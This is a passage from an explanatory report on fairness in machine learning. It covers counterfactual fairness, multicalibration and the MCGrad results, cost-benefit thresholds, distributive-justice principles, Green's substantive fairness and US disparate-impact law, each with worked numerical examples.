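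They also proved that, for almost every population, if a policy satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness, there is another policy that every decision-maker in a broad class would prefer. In the college example, this class includes everyone who wants more graduates and either wants more diversity or is indifferent to it, however they weigh the two. The better policies set a separate cut-off for each group. The theorem doesn't cover decision-makers who rank applicants within a group differently, or who value something else entirely.

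The result also covers some definitions that change the decision instead of the attribute, such as equal admission rates among students who would graduate if admitted. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2023) uses "counterfactual" in this sense, comparing error rates based on what would have happened to patients without treatment.

Counterfactual fairness produced the most extreme policy in the simulation, a lottery. A simple case shows why. Suppose that test scores are either high or low, and that high-scoring white applicants have the best chance of admission, 60%. Had such an applicant been Black, she would have had a 70% chance of a high score and a 30% chance of a low one. Counterfactual fairness then requires:

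0.7 × (chance for high-scoring Black applicants) + 0.3 × (chance for low-scoring Black applicants) = 60%

Neither chance can be above 60%, the highest anyone has, so both must be exactly 60%. A low-scoring white applicant's chance must equal the average chance of the Black applicants she might have been, which is also 60%. So the college has to give everyone the same chance, whatever their score. If it also recorded age, which race does not affect, it could admit students by age but still not by score.

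A defender could reply that a college should be fair to each applicant even when this hinders its other aims. That reply is harder to make when the policy admits fewer people from the group it was meant to protect. But Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a similar result for ordinary equalised odds, so the criticism is not specific to causal definitions.

The lottery also depends on uncertainty about each person's counterfactual score. If a change of race would move every applicant's score by the same amount, say 50 points, a college could satisfy the definition with cut-offs 50 points apart. The second law school model avoids a lottery by assuming a fixed shift of this kind. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare, since race probably affects different students' scores in different ways.

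## Can a model be made accurate for many overlapping groups at once?

A developer can make a model's scores accurate for many overlapping groups at once if the data include enough people from each group and the features distinguish the groups. Multicalibration, the condition to aim for, requires scores to be calibrated within every subgroup in a large collection. It needs only a list of subgroups or a rule for generating them, not a measure of similarity or a causal diagram. Researchers disagree about whether developers need special methods to achieve it. On tables of data, ordinary training has often done about as well as specialized algorithms, but engineers at Meta report gains from specialized algorithms on most of the models they tried.

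### Correct scores, not equal results

As in the earlier lending example, a bank that ignores credit records can have calibrated scores even though it gives 70% to people with good records, 90% of whom repay. To address this, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. It requires scores to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. If the collection includes people with good records, the bank's scores fail because they are 20 points too low for that group.

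With S for the score, Y = 1 for repayment and ε for the tolerance, the condition is:

|P(Y = 1 | S = s, person in g) − s| ≤ ε, for every subgroup g in the collection and every score s

The definition exempts a small fraction of each group, because some scores go to too few people to check. The collection can include every large enough subgroup that a simple rule picks out, such as all those defined by combinations of four attributes. The rules don't have to use a protected attribute.

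Multicalibration requires correct scores in each group, whereas parity across many subgroups requires equal results. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the difference with a forecaster who predicts the weather in two cities a year ahead. For each of ten days, the forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain and city B 20%. It then rains on eight of those days in A and two in B. The forecasts are calibrated in both cities, but the days that stayed dry had a forecast of 80% in A and 20% in B. The mayor of A could complain that the forecaster treated her sunny days worse. The researchers reply that nobody could have told the sunny days from the rainy ones in advance.

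They make the same point about Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease much more common among Ashkenazi Jews. A company that predicts genetic risk should not lower its predictions for Ashkenazi customers to match everyone else's, or base them on ancestry alone. Multicalibration would make it look for differences in risk within each population, even if Ashkenazi customers still got more false alarms.

Adding groups never makes the calibration requirements contradict each other, because a model that predicted everyone's true probability would be calibrated in every group. Such a model would not necessarily satisfy parity, since true probabilities usually differ between groups.

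### Correcting one cell at a time

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues works on cells, each containing the members of one subgroup whose scores fall in a narrow band, such as women with scores near 70%.

1. Start with a score of 50% for everyone, or with the scores of an existing model.
2. Look for a cell where the average outcome differs from the average score by more than the tolerance. Skip cells with very few people.
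3. Shift every score in the cell by the difference, keeping scores between 0 and 1.
4. Sort people into cells again using the new scores, and repeat until no cell is off by more than the tolerance.

Suppose a lender's collection has four groups: women, men, people under 40 and people over 40. Each combination of age and sex makes up a quarter of applicants. Younger women repay 90% of the time and everyone else 50%:

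| | Younger women | Older women | Younger men | Older men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True repayment rate | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Starting score | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After correcting women | 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| After correcting people under 40 with scores of 70% | 90% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| After correcting people over 40 with scores of 70% | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first correction made the scores of older women worse, and the third had to undo the damage. With thousands of overlapping groups, it might seem that such corrections could go round in circles forever. They can't, because each one lowers the model's mean squared error, the average of (Y − S)² over everyone. If the outcomes in a cell are higher than the scores by d on average, adding d to the scores reduces the cell's mean squared error by:

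average of [(Y − S)² − (Y − S − d)²] = 2d × d − d² = d²

Correcting a cell that holds 10% of people and is off by 0.2 lowers the overall error by 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004. The error is 0.25 when everyone has a score of 50%, and it can't fall below zero, so the algorithm can make at most 62 corrections of this size.

This also explains why multicalibration reduces accuracy so little. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can turn any model into a multicalibrated one whose squared error is almost no higher, and often lower. The new model may be more complicated because it has to store all the corrections.

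The guarantee covers only the groups in the collection. Suppose that only Black men and white women repay, as in a lending version of the fairness gerrymandering example. A score of 50% for everyone is then calibrated for each race and each sex, so the algorithm would not change the scores unless the collection also included combinations such as Black women.

### Multiaccuracy

A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, drops the score bands. It requires only that each group's average score be close to its average outcome:

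|average of (Y − S) over g| ≤ ε, for every subgroup g in the collection

In the lending example, a developer who wanted only multiaccuracy would raise women's scores by 20 points, then raise everyone under 40 by 10 points and lower everyone over 40 by 10. The scores would be 80% for younger women, 60% for older women, 60% for younger men and 40% for older men. The average is now right for women, men, younger people and older people, so the process stops, even though every individual score is off by 10 points. The errors remain because the corrections treat age and sex as separate effects, while younger women's advantage comes from the combination of the two.

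Multiaccuracy needs less data. The developer can list the groups before looking at any outcomes, but the cells in multicalibration depend on the current scores, which depend on earlier corrections to the same data. Reusing the data in this way makes it easier to mistake chance patterns for real ones. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) converts earlier results on multicalibration to a common scale and proves how much data the best possible method needs. Apart from slowly growing factors, the requirements are:

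| | Data needed grows with | Effect of halving the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration for the whole population | 1/ε² | 4 times as much data |
| Multiaccuracy | 1/ε² | 4 times |
| Multicalibration, best possible method | 1/ε³ | 8 times |
| Multicalibration, original algorithm | 1/ε⁷ | 128 times |

The figure for multiaccuracy comes from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. The figure for the original algorithm is an amount of data guaranteed to be enough, so the algorithm may need less in practice. With a short, fixed list of groups, multicalibration also needs data in proportion to 1/ε², because the developer can use the average outcome for each combination of group memberships as the prediction.

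The best method needs only about twice as much data for a million groups as for a thousand. The size of the smallest group matters more than the number of groups. Under the bound for multiaccuracy, protecting a group that makes up 0.5% of the population takes 20 times as much data as protecting one that makes up 10%. In the worst case, searching for a bad cell is as hard as searching for violations of parity, because both are equivalent to agnostic learning.

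### When ordinary training is enough

If the members of a group who receive the same score are scored too high or too low on average, shifting their scores would lower the model's squared error. A model that ordinary training has brought to the lowest possible error should therefore have no such errors left, at least among those it is flexible enough to correct. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves a version of this. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible network, which real training may not do, and it doesn't identify which groups a given network will score accurately.

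In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. For each dataset, they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women or married people over 60, and left out groups smaller than 0.5% of the data. They then compared ordinary training with the original multicalibration algorithm, a newer family of algorithms and simpler methods that ignore groups. One of the simpler methods, isotonic regression, corrects each score without reversing the order of any two people.

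A multicalibration algorithm needs data that the model has not already learned from, so the developer has to hold some back from training. Earlier experiments often left this loss of training data out of the comparison. Hansen and colleagues accounted for it by letting the ordinarily trained models learn from the held-back data too. They ran the multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on tabular data alone, trying many settings.

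These are the results for a US survey of medical care. The figures are the calibration error of the worst-off group, roughly the average gap between scores and outcomes:

| Model | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | Newer algorithms | Original algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.076 | 0.104 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.101 | 0.104 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.090 | 0.104 |
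| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.155 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.155 | 0.104 |

The first three models were already fairly well calibrated, and neither kind of multicalibration algorithm significantly improved them. The last two were badly calibrated and improved a lot under the original algorithm, though isotonic regression achieved most of that gain for naive Bayes. The original algorithm has the same error in every row, probably because its best setting used all the data and left none for training the underlying model. Its accuracy was 83.5%, compared with about 86% for the three better models.

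Results on three of the other four tables were similar. On the fourth, a set of mortgage applications, multicalibration reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07. For a neural network, the setting that was best for the worst group lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

Multicalibration did better on images and text, where the original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six tests. In one test on images of lymph-node tissue, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. In a test on online comments, it fell from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression lowered it to 0.032. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying a simple method first, since it takes little time and has no settings to tune. A full search for good multicalibration settings took one to two hours even for a small model.

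### Letting the method find the groups

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) dispute this advice in *MCGRAD*, based on their experience at Meta. They found that many engineers struggled to say which groups needed protection and had no guidelines for deciding. With their method, MCGrad, engineers only have to list features, such as age and country, and the algorithm finds the groups.

MCGrad trains a set of small decision trees to correct the scores of an existing model. The trees can split people by their features and their current scores, so a branch can isolate a group such as people under 25 in Brazil with scores above 0.8. Because the corrections change the scores, MCGrad trains a new set of trees on the new scores. It repeats this until the error on held-out data stops falling. If the first round doesn't reduce that error, MCGrad keeps the original scores.

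Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) show in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* that this kind of method guarantees multiaccuracy if its corrections can depend on a person's group but not on the current score. If the corrections can also apply to a single band of scores, the method guarantees multicalibration once the developer rounds the final scores. The guarantee holds for every group in the collection, whereas an earlier one held only on average across groups. But the method may not need less data than older ones.

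Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, using logistic regression as the starting model. They measured its worst error across a large set of automatically generated groups, and again across the short lists of named groups that Hansen and colleagues had used:

| Method | Average reduction, generated groups | Average reduction, named groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| A newer tree-based method | 11.9% | 51% |
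| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| Original algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |

The original algorithm and the newer tree-based method were given a list of named groups, and both did much better on those groups than on the others. MCGrad, which was given no list, did about equally well on both sets.

In live tests on 27 models at Meta, MCGrad significantly outperformed a simple recalibration method on 24, and Meta adopted the MCGrad versions of those 24. In a comparison of 120 models with and without MCGrad on another Meta platform, overall calibration improved for 86%, and the median model's calibration error fell by 54%. In a later round with 65 models, 86% improved again, but the error rose by at least 26% for the worst tenth. The researchers investigated some of the failures in these comparisons and traced most of those to engineers' mistakes, such as testing a model on a different population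 from the one it was trained on.

These production results are evidence that the method is practical, but not that it made any model fairer, because the published figures measure calibration and predictive performance only for each model overall, not for subgroups.

### Telling error from noise

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, designed the measure behind the MCGrad results so that it would not single out small groups that were merely unlucky. For each group, it lines people up by score and finds the stretch of neighbouring scores where outcomes and scores differ most in total. Dividing that total by the number of people in the group gives the gap, D. The measure then compares D with σ, the noise one would expect if the scores were perfectly calibrated:

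σ = √(sum of S × (1 − S) over the group) / number of people in the group

Suppose everyone has a score of 50%. Then σ is 0.10 for a group of 25 people and 0.01 for a group of 2,500. Chance alone produces an average gap of up to about 1.6σ, which is 16 points in the small group and 1.6 points in the large one. If the observed gaps are 15 points in the small group and 5 points in the large one, only the large group gives strong evidence of a problem, though an auditor who looked only at gaps would worry about the small group. Guy and colleagues found that without adjusting for this chance variation, their measure mostly picked up noise.

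The adjustment gives small groups less weight, but the reduction is smaller than if each gap were multiplied by the group's share of the population. If scores are similarly distributed, a group that makes up 1% of the data has its gap multiplied by about 0.1 rather than 0.01. The measure still takes the maximum over all groups, so with enough groups, even a perfectly calibrated model will have some above 1.6σ.

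Dataset size probably explains part of the dispute. Hansen and colleagues' largest table had about 200,000 records, while some of those used by Tax and colleagues had more than 3 million. MCGrad reduced the error by 93% on one of the largest datasets but by only 2.8% on the medical survey, which has about 11,000 records. The smaller reduction is in line with the earlier finding that there was little to gain. With more records, an algorithm can correct smaller cells, and the measure can detect smaller errors.

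The choice of starting model may explain some of the rest. MCGrad adds a flexible set of trees to logistic regression, a simple model, so some of the gain may come from having a better model. Hansen and colleagues would have asked how well the trees did when trained directly on all the data, a comparison the benchmark doesn't include. This objection is weaker for the 27 live tests, where the existing models already used the same kind of trees.

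### Biased outcomes, missing features and harmful uses

Multicalibration compares scores with recorded outcomes, so it inherits any bias in those records. The hospital program that used cost to represent need could have been multicalibrated for cost and still ranked Black patients below equally ill white patients. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues state that their method does not address unfair data.

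Outcomes can also be missing. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show how to check and correct scores in some cases of this kind, such as when a hospital has a sample of patients with a disease but doesn't know who among everyone else has it. Suppose 10% of the population has the disease, and 30% of the known patients fall into a cell that holds 10% of the population. The rate of disease in the cell is then:

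(0.10 × 0.30) / 0.10 = 30%

If the cell's average score is 20%, the model underestimates its risk by 10 points. The calculation requires a reliable figure for how common the disease is, and known patients who are typical of everyone who has it. If doctors miss the disease more often in one group, that group's rate will look too low, and adjusting the scores to match it would make them less accurate.

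A second limit is that the method protects only groups that the features can describe. If a bank knows only whether its applicants belong to a disadvantaged community, it has to give every member the same score, and the creditworthy members get no protection. The same problem arises to a lesser degree when a bank has made few loans in the community and has little data to learn from. MCGrad doesn't need a list of groups, but it can't find errors that affect a religious minority unless some combination of features distinguishes its members.

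Even a perfectly accurate score does not settle how an organisation should use it. Members of a group may be less likely to repay because discrimination has lowered their wages, and an accurate score will reflect that. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that a lender might then have good reason to favour the group, and suggest doing so after making the scores accurate. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) gives an efficient way to turn such scores into decisions that satisfy a chosen fairness constraint across overlapping groups. But the lender has to choose to use the scores this way. A company that profits from late fees could instead use them to find the people most likely to fall behind and offer them its worst loans.

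## Should fairness be judged by what decisions do to people's lives?

Judging a system by its effects on people's lives can reveal harms that comparing error rates misses, but someone must then decide how much each benefit and harm should count. Some researchers want to weigh benefits and harms directly. Others borrow principles from political philosophy, such as giving priority to the worst-off or guaranteeing everyone a minimum. A third group thinks that what an institution chooses to build, and what it does with the predictions, matters more than any property of the model.

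### One threshold, different error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that error rates depend on how risk is spread within each group, as well as on how the decision-maker treats people. Suppose a court knows the true risk of every defendant in three groups of 1,000, and detains anyone with at least a 25% chance of reoffending:

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk defendants | 500 at 10% | 800 at 10% | 500 at 20% |
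| Higher-risk defendants | 500 at 40% | 200 at 40% | 500 at 30% |
| Would reoffend | 250 | 160 | 250 |
| Detained | 500 | 200 | 500 |
| Detained, but would not reoffend | 300 | 120 | 350 |
| False positive rate | 300/750 = 40% | 120/840 = 14% | 350/750 = 47% |

The court holds everyone to the same standard, yet the false positive rate in A is nearly three times that in B. Groups A and C have the same base rate, but their false positive rates also differ because the court's information separates low-risk from high-risk people less well in C. An auditor who saw only the false positive rates could not tell whether a group had a higher base rate, poorer data or a harsher judge.

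A biased judge would set a different risk threshold for each group. Error rates don't isolate that difference, because they average over everyone, including people whose risk is far from the threshold. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. The margin is the threshold, where a small difference in risk changes the decision.

A false positive rate can also fall while a group's situation gets worse. Suppose the police start arresting members of group A for minor drug offences, and bring in 250 more people who would not reoffend and whom the court releases. The group's false positive rate falls from 40% (300 of 750) to 30% (300 of 1,000), although the only change is that 250 more people have been arrested.

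### Weighing costs and benefits

Corbett-Davies and Goel would start from what a decision costs and what it achieves. If a medical test has a cost c, and early treatment has a benefit b for a patient who turns out to be ill, testing someone with risk r is worthwhile when:

r × b > c, or r > c / b

If the benefit of treatment is 50 times the burden of the test, doctors should test everyone with a risk above 2%. The burden includes money, inconvenience and time off work.

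A 2023 expansion of Corbett-Davies and Goel's paper applies this to diabetes, using a survey of about 15,000 American adults. The disease affects 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans. At a recommended risk threshold of 1.5%, doctors would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans, with false positive rates of 79% and 67%. To screen 75% of each group, they would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian patients and lower it to 1% for white patients. Corbett-Davies, Goel and their coauthors point out that some Asian patients at fairly high risk would then miss a useful test, while some white patients at low risk would have a needless one.

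They find a similar harm in their model of violent reoffending in Broward County, which uses a 25% risk threshold for detention. Equalising false positive rates would require thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The 2018 paper swaps the two figures, which contradicts its own explanation.) The court would then detain some white defendants whose risk is below 25% and release some Black defendants whose risk is above it, whose victims would mostly come from their own communities. In simulations, *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) found that a constraint on selection rates raised classification error by 8–10%.

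A single threshold is fair only if the same score means the same risk for everyone, and ensuring that can require using a protected attribute. Among people in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7, about 55% of women and about 65% of men reoffended. A court that ignores sex therefore holds women to a stricter standard. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and its supreme court approved the practice in 2016.

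The authors' most striking example uses data modelled on the hospital records in which Obermeyer and colleagues found that cost was a poor stand-in for need. About 1,000 of some 50,000 patients can get a place in a programme of extra care. The authors compared two ways of choosing patients by predicted cost:

| | High-cost patients enrolled | Black patients enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted chance of high costs | 758 | 205 |
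| Equal false negative rates | 747 | 113 |

Black patients were more likely to have high costs, so the first rule missed a smaller share of high-cost patients among them than among other patients. Equalising these error rates meant raising the threshold for Black patients, and 92 fewer of them got a place. Among women aged 25 to 34 the pattern reversed, and equalising the rates gave Black patients more places. The paper finds no reason in either case to let equal error rates decide how many places a group gets.

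They would instead have a developer estimate risk as accurately as possible, work out what several policies would do, and show policymakers the ones that no other policy beats on every goal. Policymakers would then choose, perhaps after surveying the public. Besides detaining or releasing a high-risk defendant, a court could offer them help. It could also set a higher risk threshold for detaining single parents, because their detention does more harm.

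Judging fairness by how decisions affect people's lives requires data on what those decisions cause, which most audits lack. A hospital needs to know how much the extra care would help each patient, and the sickest may not gain the most. In the care data, the estimated benefit had almost no correlation with a patient's number of chronic conditions (0.05). The benefit estimate comes from a simple regression, so this result is only suggestive. A randomised trial would give better evidence, but courts cannot easily run one on detention.

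### Whose costs and benefits?

The main objection is that people disagree about the values that go into the calculation. If preventing a crime is worth four times as much as avoiding a detention, the threshold is 25% and the court in the first example detains 1,200 people. If it is worth twice as much, the threshold is 50% and the court detains nobody. No dataset contains the right ratio, and surveys may not settle it either, because people tend to judge a system as fairer when it favours them.

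Disagreement matters less in the diabetes case, where the same patient bears the burden of the test and benefits from treatment, than in the case of a defendant who is jailed to make other people safer. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that these people mostly belong to the defendant's own community, but that does not compensate the person in jail. They acknowledge that burdens can differ between individuals and groups, that a single threshold may then be wrong, and that analysts sometimes have to guess at a policy's effects.

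The case against equalising rates is also weaker when risk estimates are wrong. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) considers a lender that systematically underestimates a disadvantaged group's scores. The lender makes too few loans to the group, so a fairness constraint that raises the group's selection rate is more likely to leave its members better off.

### Replacing equality with another principle

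Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, keep the comparison between groups but change what is compared and what counts as a fair result. They ask whoever designs a system to make four choices:

1. How much each combination of decision and outcome benefits or harms a person.
2. Which groups to compare. Membership should plausibly be a cause of inequality.
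3. Whether some people have a stronger claim than others, for example because of need or merit.
4. Which pattern of benefits across groups is just.

Anyone who uses a standard fairness metric makes these choices implicitly. A bank that equalises true positive rates for men and women assumes that a loan is worth the same to everybody and that only people who would repay have a claim to one. It also ignores what happens to borrowers who default, and treats equal rates as just even if both sexes end up worse off.

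Baumann and colleagues illustrate the first choice with a cancer drug. They measure harm in lost years of healthy life: 0 for a patient whom the drug cures without side effects, 0.4 for an untreated patient, and 0.8 for a treated patient who has side effects. With p as the chance of avoiding side effects, treatment is better for the patient only if:

0.8 × (1 − p) < 0.4, or p > 0.5

Now suppose that 60 of 100 majority patients and 30 of 100 minority patients have an 80% chance of avoiding side effects, and everyone else has a 30% chance. A hospital that treats only the patients likely to benefit treats 60% of one group and 30% of the other. Demographic parity at 45% would change the expected losses as follows:

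| | Majority, years lost | Minority, years lost |
|---|---|---|
| Treat those likely to benefit | 25.6 | 32.8 |
| Treat 45% of each group | 29.2 | 35.2 |

Equalizing treatment rates denies the drug to 15 majority patients who would probably benefit and gives it to 15 minority patients whom it would probably harm. This leaves both groups worse off, yet an audit of those rates would show an improvement.

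The fourth choice is where equality competes with other principles. Equality requires the same average benefit in each group. Priority, which philosophers call prioritarianism, gives extra weight to the worse-off group and picks the policy with the highest weighted total:

k × (benefit to the worse-off group) + (benefit to the better-off group), with k > 1

Sufficiency requires every group's average benefit to reach a set minimum, and accepts any inequality above it. Suppose a city has three ways of allocating places on a job-training scheme, with these average gains in yearly income:

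| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Priority score, k = 2 | Both at least $500? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | $450 | $450 | $0 | 1,350 | No |
| Policy 2 | $600 | $520 | $80 | 1,640 | Yes |
| Policy 3 | $900 | $480 | $420 | 1,860 | No |

Equality favours policy 1, although both groups would earn more under either of the other policies. Priority favours policy 3 because, compared with policy 2, A's large gain outweighs B's small loss, even though B's loss counts double. Sufficiency allows only policy 2. Maximin, the rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, also selects policy 2, because it picks the policy that is best for the worst-off group. Priority becomes maximin when k is unlimited.

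A practitioner who followed this approach would settle the four choices with the people affected before picking a metric. She would then need data on benefits, such as people's income or health a year later, whereas an ordinary audit needs only decisions and outcomes. The focus on benefits also distinguishes sufficiency from a minimum accuracy for small groups, since a model can make accurate predictions about people and still leave them with too little. Baumann's dissertation, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes a project that began with the social goal of getting rental assistance to people more effectively and built a system for it with Allegheny County in Pennsylvania.

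### Where do the numbers come from?

The weight and the minimum can look arbitrary. In the job-training example, priority switches from policy 3 to policy 2 once k exceeds 7.5, and the principle provides no basis for setting k at 2 rather than 8. Lowering the minimum to $480 would allow policy 3, and raising it to $530 would rule out all three policies. A city could tie the minimum to something concrete, such as a typical rent increase, but it would still have to defend that choice. Equality avoids the problem because its target is always a gap of zero, which may be one reason auditors prefer it.

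Baumann and colleagues concede that benefits are hard to measure and that averages can still hide badly treated people within a group. Their version of priority also applies to groups, so a destitute member of the better-off group gets no extra weight. Some theories of justice do not fit the framework. The philosopher Robert Nozick, for example, judged a distribution by how people acquired what they have, regardless of its pattern.

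### When a perfect prediction is still unjust

Ben Green argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) that unfairness can begin before a decision is made. Suppose the court in the first example could foresee exactly who would reoffend. It would make no errors, so it would satisfy both calibration and equalised odds, and it would detain 25% of group A and 16% of group B. Green argues that if A has more reoffenders because of past and present discrimination, the court punishes people in A for conditions that society imposed on them. Detention then adds to their disadvantage by making conviction more likely and future employment less likely.

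Green calls the usual approach formal fairness, because it asks only whether a decision procedure treats like cases alike. His alternative, substantive fairness, has three steps:

1. Ask whether the differences between groups reflect a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, ordinary fairness metrics are appropriate.
2. Look for reforms on either side of the decision. One kind reduces the differences before people reach it, and the other reduces what they lose if it goes against them.
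3. Ask whether an algorithm would help with any of these reforms, without assuming that it will.

For courts, the first kind of reform includes better access to education and housing, which reduces crime, and repealing offences that legislators created to control minorities. The second includes detaining fewer people and offering support to those judged high-risk. Green reports that several places stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and reoffending did not rise. He also cites evidence that detention prevents some crime in the short run but causes about as much later. Algorithms could help clear old criminal records or find defendants who need support.

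The same reasoning applies to a private employer's choice of goal. *Algorithmic Pluralism* notes that a company might want to hire locally, build a more diverse team or make up for past discrimination. Correcting the error rates of a model trained to imitate past hiring would not change the model's goal.

Human decision-makers can also undo a model's fairness. In an experiment by Green and a colleague, people who saw an algorithm's risk assessments tended to rate Black defendants as riskier than the algorithm did, and white defendants as less risky. A metric computed from the algorithm's output would not have detected this. Metrics also cannot prevent a company from choosing whichever definition of fairness suits its business, or give a rejected applicant a way to challenge the result.

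Green wants the public, and especially the communities affected, to decide how to reform a policy and whether to use an algorithm at all. Amsterdam's benefit recipients asked for that kind of say when they urged the city to drop Smart Check. Besides the model's results, a practitioner would need evidence on how people became high-risk and what happened to them after the decision. She might advise the city not to build the model.

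### What could an auditor test?

This advice is of little use to an auditor who has to report next month on whether a court's software discriminates. Green's first step is to determine whether a disparity reflects a social hierarchy, and two competent auditors could disagree about that with no calculation to settle it. The reforms may also take decades, and the court has to keep deciding cases in the meantime.

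Green's claim to escape the incompatibility theorems is also too strong for any court that still detains some people on the basis of imperfect predictions. As long as base rates differ between groups, the court has to choose between calibration and equal error rates. Detaining fewer people reduces the number affected by this choice, and offering support to the rest reduces the harm a mistake does to them, but neither removes the need to choose.

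Specific reforms are easier to test than the theory behind them. A court that stops detaining people for minor offences can compare how many defendants in each racial group lost their jobs, missed a hearing or committed another crime before and after the change. That comparison would need data on race, and someone would have to decide how many extra missed hearings to accept for each job saved.

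## What is the case for keeping protected groups?

Outsiders can check comparisons between protected groups, and such comparisons have exposed several of the best-known failures of automated decisions. They can also reveal a barrier that treats similar people alike but still keeps most of a group out. These are good reasons to keep legally protected groups in an audit, but not to limit the audit to them. The law rarely prevents an auditor from measuring more, though it does limit what an employer may do with the results.

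### Anyone with the data can repeat the calculation

Two auditors with the same table of decisions will calculate the same impact ratio, but they can reach opposite conclusions about the same employer if each writes a similarity measure or a causal diagram instead. Legislatures chose the protected attributes before anyone built the system, so a company can't easily swap in attributes that make the company look better.

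Supporters of federal data collection make a related argument. *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026) defends the yearly report on workers' race and sex that large American employers file with the EEOC. Commissioner Kotagal defended the data as a way to detect disparate impact, according to the law firm Seyfarth, but the commission voted 2–1 in December to end the collection (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*).

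Only people who have the data can easily repeat the calculation. The federal reports count current staff rather than applicants, so no one could calculate a selection rate from them. The pymetrics researchers needed the company's agreement to get one.

### The list records past exclusion

In September 2026, the attorneys general of fourteen states defended disparate-impact law in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, arguing that exclusion by race, sex, disability and similar traits can hold people back for generations. On this view, a gap between racial groups deserves more suspicion than a gap between users of two web browsers. If one employer's model rejects a Black applicant, that person may face related obstacles in housing and education, while an applicant whose browser counted against them probably won't.

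History explains why race is a protected category, but not how finely to divide it. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a June 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, calls categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" overbroad and arbitrary. The Boston hospital study made a similar criticism but favored finer categories, while the opinion uses the criticism to argue against racial preferences.

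Legal protection also doesn't depend on a group's history. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups don't face a heavier burden when they sue for discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel thinks the same reasoning applies to disparate impact.

### Group data exposed known failures

ProPublica could compare error rates by race because it had each defendant's race. Obermeyer and colleagues had patients' race and health records, which allowed them to find that a care program underrated Black patients' needs. The program predicted cost, and predicting illness instead would also help white patients whose low spending hides how sick they are, so racial data revealed a fault that affected other people too.

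The attorneys general say that looking at effects can "smoke out" disguised intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel uses the same phrase and accepts statistics as one piece of evidence of intent. The two sides disagree about whether an unjustified gap should be illegal when nobody intended it.

This track record is itself biased, because researchers find failures in the data they have. None of the 73 medical studies in the Stanford review examined disability, so they could not have found a failure that affected disabled patients as a group. The search that found the pacemaker X-rays used no demographic labels. The record is good evidence for collecting group data, but it can't show that most failures match the legal categories.

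### Similar treatment can preserve a disadvantage

*Griggs*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact, concerned a power company that required a high school diploma for its better jobs. The Supreme Court cited census figures for North Carolina, where 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school. If all the white and Black men in the state had applied, and the company had accepted everyone with a diploma, the impact ratio would have been 12 / 34 = 0.35.

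The rule treated everyone without a diploma alike. It would satisfy individual fairness under any similarity measure that put people with and without diplomas far enough apart. Yet the Court found that having a diploma had no significant relationship to doing the job well. A defender of individual fairness could reply that the measure should have ignored diplomas, as Binns's account would allow. But someone would first need a reason to suspect that the diploma requirement was unfair, and the gap between groups is such a reason.

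This argument supports comparing selection rates more than it supports the other metrics. Equalised odds and calibration rely on recorded outcomes, so they can also fail to detect an unequal starting point. A gap in selection rates is only a reason to investigate. For example, a hospital that hires only licensed nurses may have such a gap, and few people would want it to drop the licence requirement.

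### What American law still requires

US employment law handles this by asking the employer to justify the gap. A disparate-impact case under Title VII has three steps, and the Office of Legal Counsel wants to make each harder for the person who sues:

| Step | Statute | June 2026 opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Applicant | Shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact | Must show that the practice itself caused the gap, not outside factors or other practices |
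| 2. Employer | Shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Needs only a reasonable link to a valid purpose; tests and background checks get the benefit of the doubt |
| 3. Applicant | Shows that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative with less impact | Loses if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable |

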